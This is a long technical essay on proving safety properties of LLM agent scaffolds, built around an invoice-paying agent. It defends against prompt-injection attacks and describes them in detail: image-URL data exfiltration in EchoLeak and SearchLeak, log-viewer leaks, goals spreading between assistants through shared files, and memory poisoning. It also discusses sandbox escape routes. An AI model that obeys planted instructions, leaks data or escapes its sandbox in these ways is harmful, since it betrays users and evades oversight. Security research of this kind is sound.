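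The total of 1,296 runs makes the test look harder than it was. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the agent's program would never call, so the dual-LLM design usually stops it without any labels. The labels mattered in the remaining 423 runs, which include both successful attacks.

Without attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on, and no attack succeeded against it with the policies on. The 95 per cent intervals are wide because there were only 16 different tasks, ranging from 56 to 94 per cent for Randori and from 11 to 64 per cent for CaMeL with policies. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, and some of its attacked runs did not finish. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo with suitable policies, although they excluded two injections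 as outside the policies' scope.

These scores provide little evidence of noninterference. AgentDojo records whether an attacker's instruction succeeded, so an agent that leaked an account number one bit at a time through its retries could still get a perfect score.

### Worst cases and expected rates

The company may also want to know how often something happens. Havoc assigns no probabilities to replies, so a proof under havoc can bound an average but not estimate it. S1 implies that the agent's expected spending is at most $1,000 a day, whatever the model does, but the true average could be $30 or $990. If havoc allows an event, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, the proof is consistent with any probability of that event from 0 to 1.

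Treating `*` as a random choice with equal chances gives a meaningless probability. If one of 100 suppliers is fraudulent, the calculated chance of paying it is 1 per cent per payment, but a model that follows an instruction hidden in an invoice may pay it every time. Lamport and Schneider note that claims about a system's probabilities require a probability measure on its runs. For an agent, that measure has to come from evidence about the model. For example, a company that tests 3,000 invoices and finds no wrong payee can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent, but only for invoices drawn from the same source as the test. The estimate does not cover a new kind of invoice written by a fraudster, though the spending guard still applies.

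A proof can combine worst-case reasoning about the model with known probabilities if the randomness comes from outside the model. Suppose each payment above $500 needs a four-digit code, which the scaffold draws at random every morning and shows only to the manager. The scaffold accepts three guesses a day. Whatever strategy the model follows, its chance of guessing the code on any given day is at most 3 in 10,000. Over 250 working days, the chance of at least one correct guess is at most about 7 per cent.

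Plain havoc cannot establish this bound. The verifier picks the reply after the scaffold has drawn the code, so the reply can be the code, and the worst-case chance of a correct guess is 1. To get 3 in 10,000, the proof has to fix the model's strategy before drawing the code. This is valid only if nothing the model sees depends on the code, apart from the scaffold's refusals of wrong guesses. For example, if the scaffold writes the code to a log file in the invoice folder and the agent reads that file, the model can copy the code.

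## Effects on people and programs that read the model's text

The programmer had not considered that the model would read the log file that exposed the manager's code. The model's own text has readers too. A *downstream reader* is a person or program, such as a clerk, a mail program or another agent, that receives this text and acts on it outside the verified scaffold. It can often do things that the scaffold cannot.

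The scaffold may pass the model's text to a reader through an action that its guards permit, such as sending an email, opening a support ticket or writing a line to a log, and it can edit or withhold the text first. The scaffold has no control over text that reaches a reader without going through its checks, for example when a screen shows the reply while it is still arriving.

### A clerk pays $5,000 by hand

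Suppose the invoice agent ends each day with a report. Finish becomes Finish(summary), and the scaffold emails the summary to a clerk, who can pay up to $5,000 a day through the bank's website. One day the agent has paid $940 when it reads a fraudster's invoice. It then writes in its summary that a $5,000 invoice is due today and exceeds the agent's limit, and that the supplier has a new account number. The clerk reads the summary and pays the invoice.

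The company's account is down by $5,940. S1 reads "the total paid never exceeds $1,000 a day" and doesn't name the payer. It held if it refers to the agent's payments, which came to $940, but failed if it refers to the company's. The hand proof defined `paid` as the money that has left the company's account, which suggests the second reading. Under that reading, the proof's case for Finish, "the program stops and no money moves", is true only if nobody else pays anything.

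In this example, the model call returned a value of the declared type and had no other effect, so the matching argument still holds. Under the company-wide reading, the false assumption is in the email tool's contract, which implies that sending a summary moves no money.

This can happen even if the invoice contains no instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes an agent that writes too favourable a review of a research paper containing the claim that leading experts admire the work, and treats this as a failure of judgement, separate from obeying a stranger's instructions or sending data to the wrong place. Similarly, an invoice could describe its sender as a trusted partner of twenty years, and the summary could repeat the claim.

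### Displays that load images

A program can act on text without interpreting its meaning. For example, many chat windows and mail programs automatically load an image when a message contains its address. The address can carry data to whoever runs the server, as it can when a page is fetched.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from published material; they did not run it themselves. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks about something else, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and its answer includes an image whose address contains confidential data. The employee's chat window loads the image without the employee clicking anything, which sends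 the data to a server whose log the outsider reads.

The attack got past three defences. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it seemed to be written to a human. A filter removed links written in one notation but not in an equivalent one. The display loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any URL on request.

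Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both published details on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

Even a message sent only to the user can leak data. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, which let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load images from outside, and the image addresses could include links that let anyone download the user's files.

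The invoice agent can break S3 in the same way. A verifier can prove that the scaffold emails only the clerk, but if the summary includes an image address containing a customer's account number, the clerk's mail program sends that number to a stranger. Unlike the request in Radware's ShadowLeak attack, the mail program's request usually starts on the user's machine, where an employer's security software can watch for it. But in EchoLeak, that software would have seen only a request to Microsoft.

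### Streaming before the check

Now suppose the company adds a function that removes images from every reply, and shows the clerk only the cleaned text. Under havoc, the whole reply arrives at once, so a verifier can prove that everything on the screen has passed through the function. But if the real program streams the reply to the screen, the clerk sees each piece before the function runs. The call then has an effect of its own, which violates P3 for properties about what appears on the screen.

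Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. When a user clicked a link to a Microsoft page, Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions. Microsoft's safeguard made the browser treat the reply as plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser had already requested an image whose address contained the subject line of an email. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it. Varonis recommends cleaning the text as it is displayed.

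The tools that developers use to check replies have different defaults:

| Tool | What happens when a reply streams |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* | By default, the user receives each chunk of 200 tokens before the check runs on it |
| OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* | Streaming is off by default; if a developer turns it on, the checks run while the user is already reading |
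| AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* | By default, the service holds each chunk back until the check finishes |

OpenAI warns that forbidden content "may briefly appear" when streaming is on. That may be tolerable for rude language, which the program can remove from the screen. But the program cannot undo an image request that has already been sent, or a payment that a clerk made after reading the first half of a message.

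### Replies that the provider keeps

The provider may keep a copy of a reply that the scaffold discards. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test application that helps banks check the identity of new customers. Hidden instructions in one of its data sources led the model to produce a reply with an image address that included the customer's details. The application blocked the reply, but when a developer opened OpenAI's log to find out why, the log viewer displayed the image and sent the details to the attacker's server.

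The block made the leak more likely, because developers open the log to investigate blocked replies. PromptArmor reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and the service that handles OpenAI's bug reports closed the case as not applicable on 4 December. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and was working on a fix by 22 January 2026.

Even when the invoice agent's parser turns an unreadable reply into Finish, the provider's log keeps the original text, so a secrecy proof has to count the log viewer as a reader of that text. In the FIDES proof, Costa and colleagues assume that attackers do not directly observe the model's replies, but a log viewer that loads images can break this assumption by revealing part of a reply to an attacker.

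### Files that other people's agents read

The version of the invoice agent with a Write action can leave notes in the invoice folder. Suppose a purchasing assistant with a daily limit of $20,000 also reads that folder. A note saying that the company has approved a $15,000 order could lead the assistant to make a payment that the invoice agent could never make itself.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether text can spread between assistants connected only by the files their users exchange. It simulated 36 workflows, each with 3 to 12 assistants. One initial file contained an instruction to remember a goal and pass it on. An assistant that stored the instruction could copy it into a file it wrote later, where the next person's assistant would read it. The goals ranged from promoting a soft drink to repeatedly running software the attacker chose.

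On average, the goal reached 38 per cent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98 per cent of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rates for two other models fell in between. In three larger simulations with 30 assistants and three altered files each, the goal reached 60 to 80 per cent of the Luna assistants. Some chains were eight assistants long.

In the attack that produced these figures, assistants wrote the goal into a new file and sent the file to the attacker's server, which restored the exact wording. Blocking unknown destinations would stop this version, but the simulated assistants had no such block. Preparing the attack for Luna took 4,002 trial jobs. The researchers stopped searching for an attack on another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 jobs because of the cost, and had not found one that met their standard.

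Whether such text spreads widely depends on how many other agents each agent reaches. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studies ideas passing between pairs of agents in conversation, gives a rough rule that if each contact passes on an idea with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents interact with more than 1/p others. When p is 20 per cent, that means more than five others. In the larger file-sharing simulations, each affected assistant passed the goal to between 1.3 and 2.1 others until few unaffected assistants remained.

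### Memories that later sessions read

The design of an agent's memory determines whether a scaffold can check what goes into it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested two designs. In one, the model calls a tool to save a memory, so a scaffold that runs the tool could refuse the request. In the other, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to store, so the model makes no request that the scaffold could refuse.

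The tests used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a particular brand. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8 per cent of cases when the document contained added instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions. With a separate memory program, the false memory was stored and then changed behaviour in a later conversation in 41 to 74 per cent of the tests of conversational behaviour.

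In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed the effect over longer periods. They joined separate tasks into 155 sequences and added an attacker's text once, to one tool's result in an early session. For tasks of the same kind, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15 to 46 per cent of sequences, depending on which of five memory systems it used. Tuning the text to each system raised the range to 30 to 71 per cent.

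Stored text did not always have an effect. With the untuned text, four of the systems stored some version of it in almost every sequence, but only about a quarter of the later sessions that retrieved it carried out the goal. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, one system showed no later effect at all. Another carried out the goal in only 5 per cent of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45 per cent of the sequences.

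Misleading text can also reach a later session without an attacker. Willison reports that OpenAI found that some models undermined themselves during training through the summaries they wrote when their context window filled up.

A false memory, like the model's hidden memory, does not put S1 at risk for the invoice agent's own payments. It is dangerous when it reaches a session with more power. If the company's agents share one memory, a sentence stored while the invoice agent is working can influence the purchasing assistant a month later.

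### Whether readers belong in the proof

Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and deception outside the scope of their method, with good reason. Havoc allows every possible summary, including the most persuasive lie, and no test on the characters of a text can separate persuasive lies from honest reports. The clerk could already pay $5,000 before the company had an agent, and a forged letter might have persuaded the clerk to do so. On this view, the company's ordinary controls should cover the clerk's payments. The proof shows only that the agent cannot pay more than $1,000.

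That is true, but it may not be what the company wanted to know. The company bought the agent so that the clerk would not have to read every invoice, and the clerk has more reason to trust a daily report from the company's own system than a stranger's letter. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) observes that misleading text works by exploiting users' trust and needs no software flaw. The clerk is in much the same position as Randori when it paid whatever the attacker's replacement file specified.

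A proof about the company's account only has to cover what the clerk is able to do after reading the model's text. It doesn't require judging the text, which the argument for exclusion shows can't be done in a proof.

### The reader as a second arbitrary component

The verifier can treat the clerk in the same way as the model, as a component that may do anything within its powers. Let `by_hand` be the amount that the clerk has paid today. After the email, the proof adds these steps:

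```
repeat any number of times:
    amount := *
    if amount > 0 and by_hand + amount <= 5000:
        by_hand := by_hand + amount
```

The `if` line represents the bank's limit on the clerk's payments. The summary does not appear in these steps. An arbitrary clerk may obey it, ignore it or misread it, so the proof needs no theory of persuasion. The agent's total is still at most $1,000, which gives

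paid + by_hand ≤ 6000.

Moon and Varshney's theorem can cover this larger system because it doesn't require the oracle to be a language model. The combined system's actions are the agent's actions and the payments that the clerk could order, and the model and the clerk together act as the oracle. If the clerk orders a $50,000 payment, the bank refuses it, and this counts as a step with no effect, just as when the agent's guard refuses a payment.

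Effect exclusivity then has to hold for the clerk too, so every payment the clerk can make must pass through the bank's limit. A company credit card that bypasses the limit would break this assumption. The verification must also allow for the clerk making payments at any point in a run, including during a model call, because a clerk reading a streamed reply may pay before it ends.

### What the larger proof can still guarantee

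The clerk may forward the summary to the finance director, who can pay $250,000 a day. The director is then a reader as well, and so is anyone else whom the text can reach through other readers. If n readers have separate daily limits L₁ to Lₙ, the most that the company can prove is

total paid ≤ 1000 + L₁ + … + Lₙ.

| Readers with power to pay | Proven daily limit on the company's payments |
|---|---|
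| None | $1,000 |
| The clerk | $6,000 |
| The clerk and the finance director | $256,000 |
| Anyone without a limit | None |

The reader with the most power accounts for most of the worst-case total. Without the agent, the clerk and the director could already pay $255,000 a day, so the proof shows that the agent adds at most $1,000 to the worst case. The company is probably more worried that the agent's text will make the clerk more likely to make a bad payment. The proof cannot show such a change, because its limit covers every payment the clerk could make, however likely.

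The result is worse for S3. If the clerk can open the customer file and send email to anyone, an arbitrary clerk can leak the file, so S3 fails whatever the scaffold does. It would fail for the same reason even if the company had no agent.

Readers in other organisations are harder to include. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company can neither see nor control how a compromise spreads from another organisation's agent. A supplier's agent that reads a payment reference adds nothing to the sum directly, because it cannot draw money from the company's account, but it can message the clerk, who can make payments.

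The model of the reader is most useful for finding powers the company can remove. A mail program that loads images from any address makes S3 unprovable, whereas one that shows only plain text cannot leak anything this way. The company loses little by turning off image loading, but it must do so in every program that displays the text, including log viewers.

People need some of their permissions to do their work, so the bank cannot remove them all. It could require a second person to approve large payments, but if both people rely on the same summary from the model, the proof must still allow for them approving any payment. The rule helps if the second person does not see the model's text and checks the payment against a purchase order in a system that the model cannot write to. The proof then has to assume that this person does the check correctly.

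The company can also stop passing the model's words to the clerk. The scaffold could write the daily report itself, from a fixed sentence and the value of `spent`. The clerk would learn that the agent paid $940 but would not see a request for $5,000. If the report also lists the payees, the scaffold should take their names from the company's supplier table, because the `payee` field in a Pay action is free text and the model could put its message to the clerk there.

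## Writing a sound contract for the call, and what it costs

A company that finds a false assumption in its proof can widen the contract until it allows everything the call really does, as in the clerk example, where the proof covered any payment the bank would accept from the clerk. Or it can restrict the system until the narrow contract is true, as when the scaffold writes the daily report itself and the clerk never sees the model's words. Most agents need some of each, although widening the contract leaves fewer facts for the proof to use and restricting the system removes features.

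### The two contracts

The naive contract is the single havoc command from the hand proof of S1. The widened one adds the other things a call can do:

```
NAIVE             WIDENED
action := *       outcome := *
                  for each file in WRITABLE: contents(file) := *
                  elapsed := *;  assume elapsed >= 0
                  now := now + elapsed
                  repeat any number of times:
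                      request := *;  assume Permitted(request)
                      effects := effects + [request]
                      if request is a payment:
                          paid := paid + request.amount
```

`WRITABLE` lists the files that the model's tools can change. `Permitted` describes the requests that the provider carries out without the scaffold's approval. The log `effects` exists only in the proof. The widened contract still has a frame condition, under which anything it does not mention keeps its value, but a reviewer can now compare an explicit list with the real machine.

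The contract changes the files only at the moment of the call. If a program that the model started can keep running afterwards, the proof must also assume that any later read of a file in WRITABLE can return any value. Since a real call may never return, the company cannot use either contract to prove that the agent finishes its work.

### S1, S2 and S3 under each contract

Suppose the agent keeps its total in "/work/spent.txt", and its code tool can write to both "/work" and "/invoices". The provider runs a web fetch tool and a payment connector that can send money. The company has also added a reviewer, a second model that decides whether a file is relevant before the scaffold opens it:

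```
if action = Read(path) and Inside(path, "/invoices"):
    if AskReviewer(path) = Yes:
        result := ReadFile(path)
```

AskReviewer is a model call too, so the same contract applies to it.

| Requirement | Naive contract | Widened contract | Changes that recover the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: at most $1,000 a day | Proved, although false | Proof fails | Total in private storage; no payments through the connector; a date check after the call |
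| S2: reads stay in "/invoices" | Proved, although false | Proof fails | A second path check after the reviewer's reply |
| S3: the customer file stays in the company | No valid proof | Proof fails | Labels on replies; no provider tools once the conversation is secret |

S1 is false here for three reasons. The code tool can reset the total, the connector can pay without the guard, and a slow call can push a payment past midnight into the next day's allowance. The widened contract allows all three, so the verifier rejects the program until the programmer deals with each one. The scaffold moves the total to a file outside WRITABLE. It limits the connector to lookup tools, which removes payments from Permitted. It also checks the date after each call. The invariant paid ≤ spent ≤ 1000 then still holds after the call, because the contract no longer allows the call to change `paid` or `spent`.

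A check after the call need not make the agent less useful. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that compares every proposed tool call with a policy written in Lean before running it. The policy can refer to earlier events, as a spending limit has to. In tests of five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on simulated customer-service tasks, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. When the runtime returned its reason for refusing a call to the model, the agents' success rate did not change significantly. This kind of guard does not cover requests that the provider runs itself.

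For S2, the naive contract assumes that nothing changes while the reviewer is answering. Under the widened contract, the code tool may replace an invoice with a link to the payroll file after Inside approves the path. Calling Inside again after the reviewer replies repairs the proof if no program from the code tool is still running. Otherwise, the last check and the opening of the file must happen as one step, or the company must make "/invoices" read-only for the code tool.

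Neither contract gives a valid proof of S3, because S3 is not a trace property and the replies may depend on the file. This is true even if the company accepts that the provider sees the file. The widened contract adds another leak, because a request in `effects` may contain the file's contents.

To recover S3, the scaffold labels the customer file as secret and labels a reply as secret if anything in its conversation is. It blocks any outside effect that depends on a secret reply. That check comes too late for the fetch tool, which runs during the call, so the scaffold must also leave provider tools out of every request whose history contains anything secret. Payments need a separate conversation that has never contained the file.

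In LLMbda, Garby and colleagues treat a value without a label as public and trusted, which saves programmers from labelling everything. But if a programmer forgets to label a customer file, the agent can send it anywhere.

### The price of a wider contract

If WRITABLE contained every file and Permitted allowed every request, the contract would cover the real call, but it would be nearly useless, like Certora's HAVOC_ALL summary. To prove anything, the company has to remove behaviours from the contract, and each removal adds an assumption that someone must enforce.

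For example, suppose the company wants to prove that an audit log in "/work" lists every payment. The widened contract lets a call replace the log with anything, so the proof fails, even if the code tool has never touched the file. The company could use a narrower line for this file:

```
old := log
log := *
assume log begins with old
```

The proof now succeeds because it assumes that a call can add log entries but not alter or remove them. It applies to the real system only if the real log behaves the same way, for instance because it sits on a server that accepts only additions. If the company writes the `assume` line but leaves the file where it was, it hides the problem without fixing it.

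Narrow assumptions like this one take work to write and to keep true, so a programmer may be tempted to add another `assume` each time a proof fails.

### A contract that no call can satisfy

Recall the rule that the agent may pay only within 60 seconds of a manager's approval, which a slow call can break. A programmer who believes that calls are always quick adds a third line to the contract's treatment of time:

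```
elapsed := *
assume elapsed >= 0
assume now + elapsed <= granted + 60
now := now + elapsed
```

Suppose the manager approved a payment at 10:00 and the call starts at 11:00. The second assumption then requires `elapsed` to be at most -3,540 seconds, and the first requires it to be at least zero. No value satisfies both, so the verifier discards every run that continues from this point and would accept the program even if the scaffold never checked the approval.

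A vacuity check looks for this kind of mistake by asking the verifier to prove something that ought to be false:

```
expired := now > granted + 60
outcome := CallModel(history)
if expired: assert false
```

The assertion can hold only if no run reaches it. A real call can return after an approval has expired, so the proof should fail. The proof succeeds here, which reveals the contradiction. A plain `assert false` immediately after the call would not have revealed it, because calls that start in time can still return. The check must therefore cover each situation in which a guard matters.

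Tools automate part of this. Dafny (2023) gives the example of an unimplemented search method whose contract promises a position strictly between two others. When a program calls it with positions 0 and 1, no such position exists, and Dafny then proves a false statement about the result. An optional setting warns the user whenever Dafny completes a proof without using the statement it was meant to prove. The setting added about 30 per cent to verification time in early experiments, and it can miss cases. For example, it may not warn about the approval contract, because the proof that a payment is on time uses the statement being proved, which follows directly from the bad assumption.

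Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a setting that tests whether any run can reach the end of a rule when the tool ignores the rule's assertions. In one example, which has no obviously conflicting assumptions, a rule deposits money and then transfers it, using the same transaction settings for both steps. The deposit fails unless the transaction has money attached, and the transfer fails if it does, so no run reaches the assertion.

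A stricter level of the same setting flags "if p then q" statements where p is never true. The PocketFlow rule had essentially this defect, because it was about a list of tool calls that was always empty.

### Making the assumptions true on a real machine

The company can enforce most of the invoice agent's assumptions with ordinary isolation, in a form that an inspector can read and test:

| What the proof assumes | What enforces it | A test |
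|---|---|---|
| The model's tools cannot change the total | The code tool runs as a separate process, under an account with no access to the scaffold's folder | Try to overwrite the total from the code tool |
| No payment bypasses the guard | Only the scaffold's process holds credentials that can send money | Try to send $1 through the connector |
| The code tool contacts nobody | A network rule blocks its outgoing connections | Try to open a connection from the code tool |
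| The clock never runs backwards | The scaffold uses a timer that corrections to the system clock do not affect | Set the system clock back during a call |

The tests can only refute an assumption. A failed attempt to overwrite the total shows that one route is closed, but the proof depends on every route being closed. An inspector therefore also has to read the permissions and network rules, which are much shorter than the software they restrict.

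Isolation of this kind works on whole processes, files and network addresses. It can keep the code tool away from the bank, but a firewall cannot express the rule that money goes only to suppliers in the company's records. A programmer can write that rule using a programming language's types, the descriptions of data that a compiler checks before a program runs.

### Capability types in Scala

A *capability* is a program value that grants access to a resource, such as a folder or a website. Code cannot use the resource without holding the capability, and it cannot forge one. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues built the TACIT system around this idea (*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026). The model writes short Scala programs instead of requesting tools one at a time. The type of each piece of code records which capabilities it can use, and the compiler rejects a program that uses one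 it shouldn't.

TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its `map` operation applies a function to the contents, but accepts only functions that hold no capabilities and so have no outside effects. With the customer file in such a wrapper, the compiler would treat two requests differently:

```
customers.map(text => countLines(text))      accepted
customers.map(text => network.send(text))    rejected
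```

The line count also stays in a wrapper. If the program prints it, the hosted model receives only asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the number. For work that needs a language model, such as summarising a complaint, the program can pass the wrapped text to a trusted local model and get a wrapped summary back. The hosted model never receives the customer file, so this design can meet even the strict reading of S3, in which the provider counts as an outsider.

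Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a software project containing secret keys and documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 hidden instructions, and added 11 requests in which the user directly asked for secrets or tried to trick the agent into revealing them. With the wrapper, neither of the two models revealed a secret in any of its 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks came from the 11 added requests.

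The perfect score is mainly evidence about the implementation, since the compiler is supposed to rule out such leaks whatever the model does. The test checked the agent's output for secret text, so it would not have caught a leak through timing. Odersky and colleagues leave timing leaks out of scope, along with what an external command does once the agent has permission to run it.

Writing typed programs did little to hurt the models' performance. On simulated airline and retail tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool requests. On a set of real software repairs, the one model tested did slightly worse with TACIT, scoring 41.7 per cent against 43.3.

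The design still depends on the frame condition that the local model must not carry information from one request into another. The compiler cannot check this, and Odersky and colleagues make whoever runs the infrastructure responsible for ensuring it.

### Types in Haskell, and the cost of a strict policy

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes a similar approach in Haskell, with a system called ELBA (originally TypeGuard). The scaffold calls a function named `agent` and specifies the result type. The model writes a Haskell program, which the system runs only if it has that type. A Haskell program's type also shows which effects it may have, so a program whose type is simply "whole number" cannot open a file or send a message.

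Developers can also restrict which code can create a value. The invoice agent could have a type Payee that only a lookup in the supplier table can produce, and a payment function that accepts nothing else. The model could then write any program for choosing a payee, but that program could pay only suppliers in the table. This would prove the requirement that failed under plain havoc at the start.

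Zhou and colleagues tested the technique on bibliographies, allowing the agent to write only entries fetched from a trusted database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

They prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call `agent`, whatever code the model writes. In their formal rule, a call produces either a program of the right type or the value Nothing, which covers a reply that fails the type check. The rule leaves the rest of the program's state unchanged, including its record of past effects. This is the frame condition, here part of a theorem about types. It would be false if a server-side tool sent a payment during the call.

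Their main security test used tasks from a simulated Slack workspace in the AgentDojo benchmark. Every model resisted all 105 of the original attacks even with the policies off, so those attacks couldn't show whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's entire prompt with the attacker's text whenever the sub-agent read a planted instruction. They did 735 such runs with each of four models.

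| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The benchmark's automatic scoring counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs by hand and found no violation of their policy, so the perfect score depends partly on their judgement.

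With the policies on, the agents completed between 33 and 44 per cent fewer tasks. TACIT's results suggest that the typed language itself does not cause the drop. ELBA's policy lowers an agent's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read, so an agent that has opened an outside web page may no longer be able to post a legitimate message. The invoice agent would be restricted in the same way after reading the customer file. A company can choose a looser policy, but it then has to give up part of the claim.

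### Whether the guarantee weakens as models improve

Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable model does not weaken a proof of this kind, because havoc already covers the model's actions. It is still an open question whether the formal description matches the running software. They call this match a property of deterministic code that "does not weaken with model capability". Engineers can audit and repair it, whereas assumptions about a model's behaviour get harder to check as the model gets more capable.

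One objection is that the proof relies on isolation software, and better models find flaws in that software faster. The chance that somebody exploits a flaw can therefore rise even if the code stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a well-defended simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in.

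Moon and Varshney accept part of this and rely on a sandbox for faults outside their theorem. They also mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026. Flaws like this can break sandboxes that rely on the Linux kernel.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different quantities. If the proof is correct, then

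probability that S1 fails ≤ probability that at least one premise is false.

The inequality holds for every model, as Moon and Varshney argue. However, its right-hand side can grow as models improve, and the proof puts no limit on it. "Independent of the model" therefore describes the theorem accurately but is too strong a claim about the deployed agent, unless someone can show that the premises don't depend on the model either.

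How fast the right-hand side grows depends on what the model can reach. In the original invoice agent, the model can attack the isolation only through the text of its replies, which passes through a network library and a parser before it becomes one of three actions. The model can do little with a flaw in the operating system unless it can run code. If the agent has a code tool, the model can try to exploit such a flaw by running one program after another against the sandbox.

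The company could remove the code tool, or move it to a separate machine that holds no payment credentials and cannot connect to the scaffold. A model that escaped from the sandbox would then control only that machine, which cannot make payments, and would need to exploit a second flaw to get any further.
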